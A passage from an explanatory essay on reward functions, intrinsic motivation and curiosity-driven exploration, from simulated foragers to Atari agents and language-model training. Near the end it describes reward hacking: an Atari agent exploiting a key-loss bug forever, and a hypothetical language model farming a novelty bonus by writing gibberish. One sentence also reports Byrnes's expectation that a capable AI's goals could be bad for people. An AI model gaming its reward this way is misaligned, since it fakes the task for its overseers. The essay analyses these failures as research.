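Sutskever supported his doubts with the failures of 2025 models, such as a model that fixed one bug by creating a second, then fixed the second by bringing back the first. That example is now out of date. By late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires a long series of decisions about what to try and when to give up. A system as indecisive as Damasio's patients could not do this, so the models must either have something that serves as a value function or manage without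 one. We can't tell from their success which stage of training produced this ability, because developers train them extensively with rewards as well as on text prediction.

### Whether a text predictor can have goals

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection, which is that predicting text is not a goal about the world. Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, a summary of his interview with Patel, contrasts agents that learn from experience by pursuing reward with language models that mimic people. A goal in Sutton's sense gives an agent a reason to prefer one state of the world to another. During pretraining, a model's predictions cannot change the text that comes next, so the model has no outcome to bring about.

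Scott Alexander answers a broader version of this complaint in the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, arguing that a training objective does not describe the system that training produces. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but people don't do arithmetic by thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use his evolved brain to take a vow of celibacy.

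Alexander adds that brains also learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. A child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The child is then doing arithmetic, and Alexander sees no reason to describe a language model's arithmetic differently. He cites Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents its position in the line as a point on a six-dimensional spiral, and in effect rotates the spiral to compare that position with the line's length. Training for prediction produced this mechanism, but it looks nothing like a table of which word usually follows which.

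This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a text predictor can only repeat common phrases, but a weaker one to Sutton, because human goals do not come from prediction alone. In Alexander's example, a person who knows about tigers can predict a tiger's leap. That prediction would help both someone who wants to escape and a photographer who wants to stay for the picture. People run from tigers because evolution gave them a built-in rule that pain and fear are bad.

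Pretraining can still teach a model how to pursue goals. To predict a strong chess player's moves, a model has to work out which moves help the player win, or which help them lose if they are letting a child win. A pretrained model can do either, depending on the text it is continuing. Rewards in post-training then make some of these behaviours much more common than others.

Sutton's objection therefore applies to pretraining much better than to the models people use in 2026. Rewarding code that passes its tests gives training an objective that depends on results outside the text, since code that looks plausible but fails gets no reward. This doesn't establish whether the model wants those results, because by Alexander's own argument the objective does not describe the trained system.

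### Why people learn from less data

A fifteen-year-old has encountered a tiny fraction of the text a language model is trained on. Even if prediction can supply values and goals, it seems to need far more data than a child does. The greater capability of newer models has not removed this difference, because a model can outperform most people at mathematics and still have needed much more practice than they did.

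Marblestone told Patel he had a hunch that the brain's many specialised training signals explain the difference. He reasoned that machine learning favours mathematically simple losses, while evolution had many generations to select what worked and could have stored the results as a curriculum.

Marblestone also mentioned other possibilities. Next-token training teaches a model to predict later text from earlier text. Each area of the cortex might instead learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, so that it could fill a gap in the middle of a sentence as easily as continue it. Some researchers are trying to build vision systems that need less training because their design already assumes that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. Marblestone admits that neuroscientists can't tell which of these explanations are right, because they know too little about how the brain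 learns.

Sutskever accepts that evolution helps a great deal with seeing, hearing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may have a better general method of learning. This argument counts more against specific innate knowledge than against built-in rewards, because a general reward, such as one for making progress, could help with programming as much as with hunting.

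Driving is the usual example in this debate. Sutskever says that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and attributes this partly to the teenager's value function. New drivers notice immediately when they are doing badly, without a teacher scoring them. A learner who judged their own driving every second for ten hours would get 36,000 pieces of feedback, though many would be nearly identical, compared with one for a learner scored only by a driving test at the end.

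Byrnes has made a similar comparison between a person, who learns to drive with about 30 hours of practice, and a self-driving car, which took 15 years of work and $5 billion. But he denies that better reward functions explain the human advantage. He thinks a fairly simple reward function would be enough for an AI system far more capable than people, though he expects its goals would be bad for us. In his view, the reward function mainly determines what a powerful learner will try to do.

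Byrnes and Marblestone disagree less than they seem to, because Byrnes's claim is about how capable a system with a simple reward could become, while Marblestone's is about how much data it would need to get there. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at board games when rewarded only for winning, but it might have learned from fewer games with more informative rewards.

Readers who discussed the driving example with Byrnes objected that it leaves out most of the learner's preparation. At 16 waking hours a day, a 17-year-old has had almost 100,000 hours of experience with moving objects, distances and other people, and 30 hours of driving lessons add only 0.03% to that. Many teenagers have also watched other people drive for years.

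Roads also give people an advantage, because for more than a century engineers and governments have redesigned cars, signs, markings and traffic rules around human eyesight and reaction times. Many early motorists drove in ways that would now seem reckless, even though they were experienced adults. A blind person could not safely learn to drive on today's roads, however good their built-in rewards were. The driving example is poor evidence for Marblestone's hunch because the teenager differs from the car's software in experience and surroundings as well as in rewards. A fair test would keep the learner and its surroundings the same and change only the reward function.

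## Reward functions found by simulated evolution

In 2009, Singh and colleagues simulated simple agents that had to find food on a grid. They gave the same kind of learner thousands of different reward functions, one at a time, and recorded how much it ate with each. The reward function that led to the most eating rewarded more than just eating.

### The optimal reward problem

Fitness in these simulations is a score that the researchers choose, such as the number of meals in a lifetime. It stands in for an animal's number of offspring. The optimal reward function, r*, is the candidate that leads to the highest expected fitness:

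r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the history of one lifetime, F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over lifetimes in environments picked at random from the set. To score each candidate, the researchers put an untrained learner in a random environment, let it learn from the candidate reward until its lifetime ended, and added up its fitness. They repeated this in other environments and averaged the results. The search changes the reward function to increase the fitness of learners that change their behaviour to get more reward.

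Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in a longer 2010 paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that the optimal reward can never produce less fitness than a reward for fitness itself, because the fitness reward is one of the candidates. The experiments add to this by showing how large the advantage is and what the winning rewards look like.

### A hungry and thirsty agent

The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner always has food and another always has water. These corners differ between environments but stay the same for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Eating ends hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

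Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and water adds nothing to it. The agent learns by Q-learning and can sense its position, its hunger and its thirst. The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, which gives four possible situations. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 ways of giving these situations values between −1 and 1, and this one produced the most fitness:

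| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The bottom row rewards a thirsty agent more, which looks odd but hardly matters. A thirsty agent cannot eat, so this situation arises only when thirst returns just after a meal. The agent spends most of its life hungry, and in the top row thirst lowers its reward by an extra 0.04 per step.

Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst penalised thirst in this way. An agent whose reward ignored thirst could still learn to drink, because its value function would eventually connect water with food. But Q-learning passes value back only one step at a time. The first meal raises the value of eating at the food corner, a later visit raises the value of the move before that, and so on. If the water is eight moves away, the agent has to make many trips before drinking gains any value.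 With a thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward on the next step.

The size of the thirst penalty matters too. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 per step, and only a narrow range around it beat the rewards that ignored thirst. Suppose thirst returns while the agent is at the food, eight steps from the water. At 0.04 per step, walking back thirsty adds a penalty of 0.32, which is less than the 0.5 reward for a meal. At 0.4 per step, it would add 3.2, more than the reward for six meals, and the agent would do better to stay near the water. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents ate too little.

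The small negative rewards for hunger also encourage exploration. The agent's estimates for all actions start within 0.001 of zero. If an action leads to a reward of −0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1, its estimate falls to about −0.005, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. A reward of 0 for every hungry step does not have this effect. Singh and colleagues suspect that this is why the simplest fitness reward, which was positive after a meal and 0 otherwise, did very poorly.

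The winning reward function doesn't specify where the food and water are. Each agent learned their locations itself, and ended up walking back and forth between the two corners. Its choices remained mostly random in rooms off this route, because it rarely went there. Keramati and Gutkin's formula treats water as a need in its own right, but here thirst became unpleasant only because it interferes with eating.

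### Opening boxes before there is food

A second experiment produced a reward for something that looks like play. It used the same grid, with two boxes added in different corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

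In one version, the boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing it did during that time could raise its fitness. Singh and colleagues tested about 54,000 reward functions that could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes. The best ones were:

| Situation | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
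|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both reward functions make opening a box better than doing nothing, even when the agent gets no food from it. In the second version, the agent therefore spent the half of its life without food learning where the boxes were and how to open them. When food appeared after step 10,000, it began eating at nearly its full rate, while an agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

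The best reward also led agents to run between the two boxes. A box takes ten steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box usually takes fewer, so running between them produces more meals than waiting at one. Agents with the fitness-based reward mainly stayed near one box. Other candidate rewards led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents did not stop to eat.

Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between rewards for bodily needs and rewards for play or exploration. Food and sex are more directly tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but all three are only predictors of it.

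The experiment is weaker evidence that evolution would discover play without help. The researchers decided that the reward could depend on the boxes, so the search did not have to identify them as relevant. They also chose the 10% closing rate to make running between the boxes worthwhile. The result shows that a reward for play can raise fitness and how it does so, but not how often such a reward would evolve in a more complex world.

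### Why limited learners need other rewards

An agent can get more food when it is also pursuing something else. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the learner's limits. They tested an agent in a world of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible.

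The agent chooses its moves by planning a fixed number of steps ahead. If it can look four steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, none of its plans contains a reward, so it picks a move at random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for doing something it had not done recently:

reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The term 1 − 1/c is 0 if the agent last took the action one step ago, 0.5 if two steps ago and 0.9 if ten steps ago. The weights a and b come from a search for the combination that leads to the most worms.

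The benefit of the extra reward depended on how far the agent could plan. With no planning, every agent moved at random, so the reward made no difference. With eight steps of planning, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, a reward for worms alone was already optimal. The extra reward helped at planning depths in between, and in some cases it helped at least as much as two more steps of planning.

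In another version, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but could see a worm only when standing on it. It also could not remember which corridors it had just searched.

| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for worms only | 0.1 |
| Random moves | 60 |
| Best reward found | 745 |
| Able to remember which corridors it had searched | 1,153 |

The agent rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one moving at random, because it kept returning to a place where it had once found food. The best reward function weighted eating at 0.147 and doing something new at 0.989. This reward made up for much of the agent's missing memory, though an agent that had the memory did better.

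The best extra reward depends on the learner's limitations. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a grid with a dark room of two squares that the agent cannot tell apart. When rewarded only for eating worms, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because it predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 138 worms per 10,000 steps. The best reward strongly penalised places where the agent's predictions kept failing and slightly rewarded exploration. With this reward, the agent learned to take another route and ate 895 worms, close to the 903 for the best possible agent that avoids the room. Sorg compares the penalty to anxiety.

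The best reward can also depend on how long the agent will live. In another of Sorg's simulations, the designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1, however long the agent lives. Worms are easy to find and eat, but to get a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. For lives of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward led agents to live almost entirely on worms, because there was too little time to learn to fish and benefit from it. At 26,000 steps, it led them to fish.

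If an agent could always find the behaviour with the highest expected fitness, it would need no reward other than fitness. Sorg concludes that other rewards become less useful as an agent's limits disappear. This fits Byrnes's view that a fairly simple reward would be enough for a very capable AI system. But Sorg notes that the real world is too large for an agent to model exactly, so some limits will remain.

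Sorg finds the same idea in an economic theory by Samuelson and Swinkels about why people stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. People sometimes misidentify snakes, and mistaking a dangerous one for a harmless one can be fatal. A general fear of snakes makes up for this weakness.

By the same reasoning, a reward designed for a weak learner can hold back a stronger one. If a designer gave the corridor agent a perfect memory but left the weight of 0.989 on doing something new, the agent would have a reason to wander when it could go straight to the worm. A designer who improves the learner therefore has to recheck the reward function.

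### Ackley and Littman's inherited goals

David Ackley and Michael Littman had already combined evolution and learning in a simulation in 1991. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks. An action network chose its moves, and an evaluation network judged how good its situation was. The agent inherited both, but only the action network changed during its life. It learned from the change in its own evaluation:

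reward = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

If the agent's evaluation of its situation rose from 0.4 to 0.6 after a step towards a plant, the agent became more likely to repeat that move. This reward for a rise in evaluation has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's reward for a fall in drive, except that evolution had to discover which situations were good. Singh and colleagues note that the inherited network resembles a value function more than a reward function, because it assigns value to situations that lead to food as well as to the food itself.

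Ackley and Littman (1991) compared agents that could both evolve and learn with agents that could do only one or neither. Populations with both abilities lasted longest. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) reports that the 1991 paper includes no statistical tests and leaves out many of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world as closely as they could and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. They also tested short lists of rules that learning could adjust, in place of the neural networks.

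| Average survival in steps | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 | not tested |

Populations that moved purely at random lasted 864 steps. Agents that combined evolution and learning again lasted longest, but most of the benefit came from learning. With neural networks, evolution alone did slightly worse than random movement. Agents that only learned lasted almost as long as agents with both abilities, even though they inherited nothing and selection therefore could not improve their goals. This suggests that inherited goals added little in the neural version.

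The cut-off at 2,000 steps may be part of the reason. According to the popular book *Out of Control*, successful individuals in the original world lived for 25,000 steps. Evolution needs many generations to improve a goal, while learning can help within one lifetime, so short runs favour learning. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo chose the cut-off because their computing power was limited. At that point, 12% of the neural populations with both abilities were still alive.

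Ackley and Littman let evolution find a reward function. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead proposes one that already matches evolutionary fitness, so that ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise fitness directly. By Sorg's argument, this should work best for a learner with few limits.

### Evolved programs and gradients

Testing every candidate reward function soon takes too much computation. For the version of the boxes experiment with food throughout, testing 54,000 candidates in 200 environments for 10,000 steps per life requires 108 billion steps, and the researchers also had to try several learning rates for each candidate. The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of situations that can be given separate reward values. With five possible values for each situation, seven situations give 78,125 reward functions and twenty give about 95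 trillion. For a large language model, each candidate could require another expensive training run.

Niekum (2010) made the search more efficient by evolving reward functions as small computer programs in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. This method, genetic programming, produces new programs by varying the ones that have done best so far. In the world of the hungry and thirsty agent, it found a program that led to higher fitness than the best reward function from the original search, partly because it could use any number as a reward, not only those on a fixed list.

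Niekum also tested whether evolution could find which inputs the reward should depend on. When the programs could use the agent's position as well as its hunger and thirst, progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but the final result was slightly better. Adding two or four meaningless random numbers to the inputs slowed the search relatively little. These results partly answer the objection that researchers had picked out the relevant features in advance, though four distracting numbers are few compared with what an animal sees and hears.

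A gradient method avoids starting a new life for every candidate. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjust the reward while the agent is alive. The agent's reward affects its plans, its plans affect its actions, and its actions affect the designer's score. The algorithm multiplies these effects to estimate how a small change in the reward would change the score:

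effect of reward on score = effect of reward on actions × effect of actions on score

Suppose raising the weight on new actions by 0.01 makes the corridor agent 2 percentage points more likely to try another corridor, and each percentage point yields 3 extra worms. The estimated gain is 6 worms, so the algorithm raises the weight a little and estimates again.

The extra computation at each step is proportional to what the agent already uses to plan. Sorg's thesis reports that in several environments the gradient method produced better agents than the designer's own reward did, and extends the method to the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* builds on the same framework and likewise describes the original exhaustive search as impossible to scale up. But the gradient method needs the designer's score during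 the agent's life, and animals receive no such score from evolution.

All these methods also depend on choosing the right measure of fitness. *Out of Control* recounts how Ackley edited the genes of his evolved creatures so they could use resources they had been missing. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted they would last more than 300 generations. A search would therefore have chosen his version if it scored individuals but rejected it if it scored populations.

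### Rewards in a changing world

An optimal reward function is optimal only for the environments used in the search. If the rules of the hungry and thirsty agent's world changed so that it could eat while thirsty, it would still go to the water because of the 0.04 penalty for thirst. It could learn new routes and habits, but it would keep treating thirst as bad.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tries to solve this by letting the reward function change between generations. The simulated creatures live in a three-dimensional world with plants, other creatures and objects they can collect or give away. Each creature inherits from its mother weights that determine how rewarding different things are, and an expectation of how much reward each will bring. When it becomes a parent, it passes on both, adjusted to reflect its own experience. Bailey sets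 no fitness score. Creatures that behave badly die, and the population may die out.

In Bailey's tests, the population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new objects. With a fixed reward function, the creatures could only have looked for new ways to get the same rewards. Bailey does not expect the process to find the best possible rewards and notes that living things often settle for less than the best too.

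Passing on the results of experience is usually much faster than waiting for helpful mutations. *Out of Control* reports that when Ackley and Littman compared the two kinds of inheritance on difficult problems, inheriting what parents had learned led to solutions almost twice as good. Animals mostly cannot pass on what they learn through their genes. A designer can easily build this kind of inheritance into software, but then gives up some control over which rewards the software ends up with. In Bailey's world, only survival limits how far the rewards can drift, and a reward that helps creatures survive may not be one a designer would want.

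## Curiosity rewards in exploring agents

Sorg and colleagues' corridor agent earned a reward for doing something it had not done recently. It could keep track of what it had done because its world had only a few situations, which it met many times. A video game has so many possible screens that a player may never see exactly the same one twice. To make agents explore such games, researchers needed a novelty reward that did not depend on situations repeating exactly.

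### Why a distant reward teaches nothing

The standard test for curiosity rewards was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level. Before scoring any points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder to reach a key. DQN, an early program that learned to play many Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

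This failure follows from the formula for the reward prediction error. If all values start at 0 and no reward arrives, the error at every step is 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0. Climbing the right ladder produces the same error as walking into a wall, so the agent learns nothing until it reaches the key by chance. If that took ten correct moves in a row, each picked at random from four options, the agent would succeed about once in a million attempts.

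Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent moving at random in Montezuma's Revenge finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps. Several later programs reliably scored about 2,500 without any reward for exploring. But rewards in the game can be hundreds of steps apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for only 5% of its full value, compared with 74% for a discount factor of 0.999.

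### Three formulas for curiosity

The simplest way to reward novelty is to count visits. If n is the number of times the agent has been in a situation, a bonus of 1/√n gives it 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. Counting fails when almost every situation is new, so many researchers use prediction errors instead. Neural networks make smaller errors on things that resemble their training examples, so a large error suggests that the agent has found something unfamiliar.

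Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward errors in predicting what the agent's own action will do. They do not try to predict every pixel, because an agent watching leaves in a breeze could never predict where each leaf would be and would stay curious about leaves forever. Instead, they train a network to compare the screens before and after a step and work out which action the agent took. The network condenses each screen into features, a list of numbers that describes what the agent can affect, and it has no reason to include the leaves. Another network predicts the next screen's features from the current ones and the action. The reward is

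reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The double bars and the square mean that the squared differences are summed, and η (eta) scales the reward. Suppose η is 1 and the network predicts 0.2 and 0.5 for two features whose actual values are 0.6 and 0.2. The reward is (0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.125. Once the network has learned to predict 0.5 and 0.3, the reward for the same event falls to 0.01.

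Burda and colleagues' method, random network distillation (RND), does not involve predicting the future. A network with random, permanently fixed weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. The numbers have no useful meaning, but they are always the same for the same screen. A second network learns to reproduce them, and its error is the reward:

reward = ‖second network's output − fixed network's output‖²

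This rewards the agent for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen. Burda and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by training the second network on many images of 0 and a varying number of images of another digit. The more examples of that digit the network had seen, the smaller its error on new images of it.

Learning progress rewards an improvement in prediction instead of an error:

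reward = average error before − average error now

An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error receives a reward of 0.2 when that error falls from 0.5 to 0.3. It gets no reward from an activity it can already predict perfectly, or from one it cannot learn to predict any better. This reward has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's reward for a fall in drive, with prediction error in place of bodily need.

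### Learning progress from Schmidhuber to Oudeyer and Kaplan

In 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. He expected the agent to seek out what it could not predict, learn to predict it, and then get bored and move on. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he pointed out that if some events are random, the errors never shrink and the agent never gets bored. He proposed rewarding changes in the reliability of the predictions instead.

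Schmidhuber tested a curious agent in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed rules. The agent's errors on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times as fast as those of an agent that explored at random, because it concentrated on the states where it could still improve. It received a negative reward when its predictions became less reliable, so it could not increase its total reward by forgetting something and learning it again.

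Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan wanted robots to develop as infants do, moving from easy activities to harder ones. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a problem with rewarding a robot for reducing its error when it can do several things. If its error is 0.8 when it tries to grip a toy and 0.1 when it looks at a wall, switching from the toy to the wall lowers its error by 0.7 although it has learned nothing. To solve this, the robot divides its experience into regions of similar situations and measures progress separately in each.

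In the first experiment, a simulated two-wheeled robot tried to predict its distance from a toy. The robot could make sounds in three ranges of pitch. One range made the toy move at random, and another made it jump to the robot. The third kept the toy still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict. Later it switched to keeping the toy still and learning how its wheels changed the distance. It rarely made the sounds that caused random movement. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the effect of its wheels about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

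Oudeyer and colleagues then put a real robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite and hit. The robot also moved from easy activities to harder ones and avoided those it could learn nothing from.

### Curious agents in video games

Pathak and colleagues tested their reward in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms based on the game Doom. The agent got a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. When it started 270 steps from the vest, an agent without curiosity never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. At 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in two thirds of the runs, though there were only three runs of each method. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels succeeded at 270 steps but never at 350. Agents that received random numbers as their curiosity reward also failed, so the benefit did not come merely from added noise.

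In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying stopped it from reaching new parts of the game. Its progress ended at a pit that took a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent kept falling in, so it never found out that there was anything new on the other side.

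*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) extended this approach to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended. Agents using the kind of features Pathak used still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, curiosity can raise the score because hitting more bricks creates less familiar patterns, while losing brings back the original wall. When one curious agent controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the game software.

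These results are partly due to game designers, who place rewards along the path a curious person would take. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play. Curiosity might be much less useful to a robot in a warehouse or hospital than it was to an agent playing Breakout.

For the best-known result, Burda and colleagues added the RND reward to the game score in Montezuma's Revenge and trained most agents on about two billion frames.

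| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with score and RND reward | 8,152 |
| Agent with score only | 2,497 |
| Agent with score and a reward for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 |
| Best earlier result without human demonstrations or access to the game's memory | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

Curiosity makes a distant reward easier to find but doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. Even without the score, agents with the RND reward found more than half the rooms. But in Pitfall!, another game with very rare rewards, the agent with both the RND reward and the score as rewards scored −3.

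Burda and colleagues estimated the future score and the future curiosity reward separately, then added the two values. The score estimate stopped at the end of each game, but the curiosity estimate continued into the next one. This made the agent more likely to risk dying to reach a new room. If the score estimate had also continued, the agent could have repeatedly collected an easy reward near the start and then died to restart the game.

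RND did not solve long-term planning. To finish the first level, a player has to collect at least three of the four keys and save two of them until near the end, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). Opening an earlier door immediately raises the score and gives access to a new room, so the agent receives both game and curiosity rewards for using its keys too early. One long training run finished the level, but only once.

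Later methods have far surpassed these scores. Go-Explore stores places that the agent has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports average scores of 43,763 and 666,474 points for two versions, although both were partly trained without the random disturbances that Burda and colleagues used. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore later beat the human world record of 1.2 million. The researchers first had to repair the game software, which had turned any score above one million into a penalty of one million.

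The game's own score can also trap an exploring agent in a loop. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug in which an agent carrying a key jumps off a rope in one room, loses the key and gets a reward. A new key eventually appears in the first room, so the agent can repeat this forever. The researchers had to detect the trick and replace any copy of the agent that used it.

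### The noisy television

A television showing random pictures is the standard example of how curiosity can fail. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. Suppose also that the agent's error in a new room starts at 1 and halves with each visit. Once the agent has learned that the screen is random, the rewards are:

| Visit | Room: prediction error | Room: learning progress | Screen: prediction error | Screen: learning progress |
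|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |

From the fourth visit to the room on, an agent rewarded for errors earns more by watching the screen. A thousand visits to the room would earn it a total of about 2, while a thousand looks at the screen would earn 250. An agent rewarded for learning progress cannot earn more in total than the error it started with. If its first prediction for the screen is 0, its average error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as it learns the odds, so it earns 0.25 in total.

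In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Curious agents usually learned to reach the goal every time if the maze had no television. Adding the television made them learn far more slowly, though some eventually succeeded. Pathak's features did not solve the problem, even though they had worked well when white noise covered 40% of the screen in the Doom maze. The agent could not affect that noise, but it could change the channel, so training could lead the features to represent the television.

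An agent can get stuck even when there is no television in its environment. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that scored 400 ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game software sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent near the boundary between the rooms could not tell whether its next step would take it across. Each crossing produced a prediction error that learning could not remove.

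RND avoids this trap because its fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen. The curiosity reward from a television with ten channels would eventually fade, but white noise could keep producing it because almost every picture would be new. RND also draws agents towards danger. Once they had collected the rewards they had learned to get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest this happens because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

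Another option is rewarding the variance of prediction errors instead of their size, which can help in random environments, according to *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022). Rewarding learning progress deals with the problem most directly, but progress is harder to measure because the agent has to compare errors over time, and a few lucky predictions can look like progress. Like the reward for improvement in Byrnes's birdsong example, it also gives a slow learner little reason to practise.

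In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to calculate learning progress in complex environments. That objection is now weaker. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that an agent rewarded for learning progress coped well with random disturbances in Atari games. The agent made meaningful progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

### Curiosity in language-model training

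Like an agent looking for the first key, a language model rewarded only for its final answer gets no reward along the way. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists intrinsic rewards, more random sampling and tree search among the ways to make models explore.

Text generation differs from video games because the next situation is always the old text plus the token the model chose, so all the randomness comes from the model itself. A model can therefore become its own noisy television, earning novelty rewards from randomness it produces. Suppose a developer uses the next-token loss, −ln p, as a novelty bonus for each token the model writes, so that less probable tokens earn more. A model that picked uniformly at random from 50,000 tokens would earn an average of 10.8 per token for writing gibberish. Even if the developer multiplied the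 bonus by 0.001, a thousand tokens of gibberish would earn 10.8, compared with perhaps 1 for a correct answer.

A developer could instead reward unusual lines of reasoning. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a geometry problem, seven using coordinates and one using similar triangles. A bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of solutions that share an approach, gives each coordinate solution 0.38 and the similar-triangles solution 1.

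A bonus for new lines of reasoning requires a definition of "new", which is hard to give. Renaming the variables in a solution changes many tokens but leaves the reasoning the same, while changing one plus sign to a minus can produce a different but wrong argument. Giving the bonus only to correct solutions avoids rewarding wrong arguments, but the model then has no incentive to explore problems it cannot yet solve.

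Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, first trained large language models without any reward. They took the idea from experiments in which rats explored a maze with no food. When the experimenters later added food, the rats' performance improved abruptly, which suggested they had already learned the layout. The psychologist Edward Tolman called this latent learning.

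In the language-model version, a model wrote several answers to each question, and nobody checked them. Training then made all of them more probable, within limits on how far the model could change. In the next stage, the model received ordinary rewards for correct answers. The researchers compared this sequence with using rewards throughout, and averaged the results over six sets of mathematics problems.

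| Model | Before training | After unrewarded stage | Rewards throughout | Unrewarded stage, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 12.1% | 22.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 17.8% | 25.8% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
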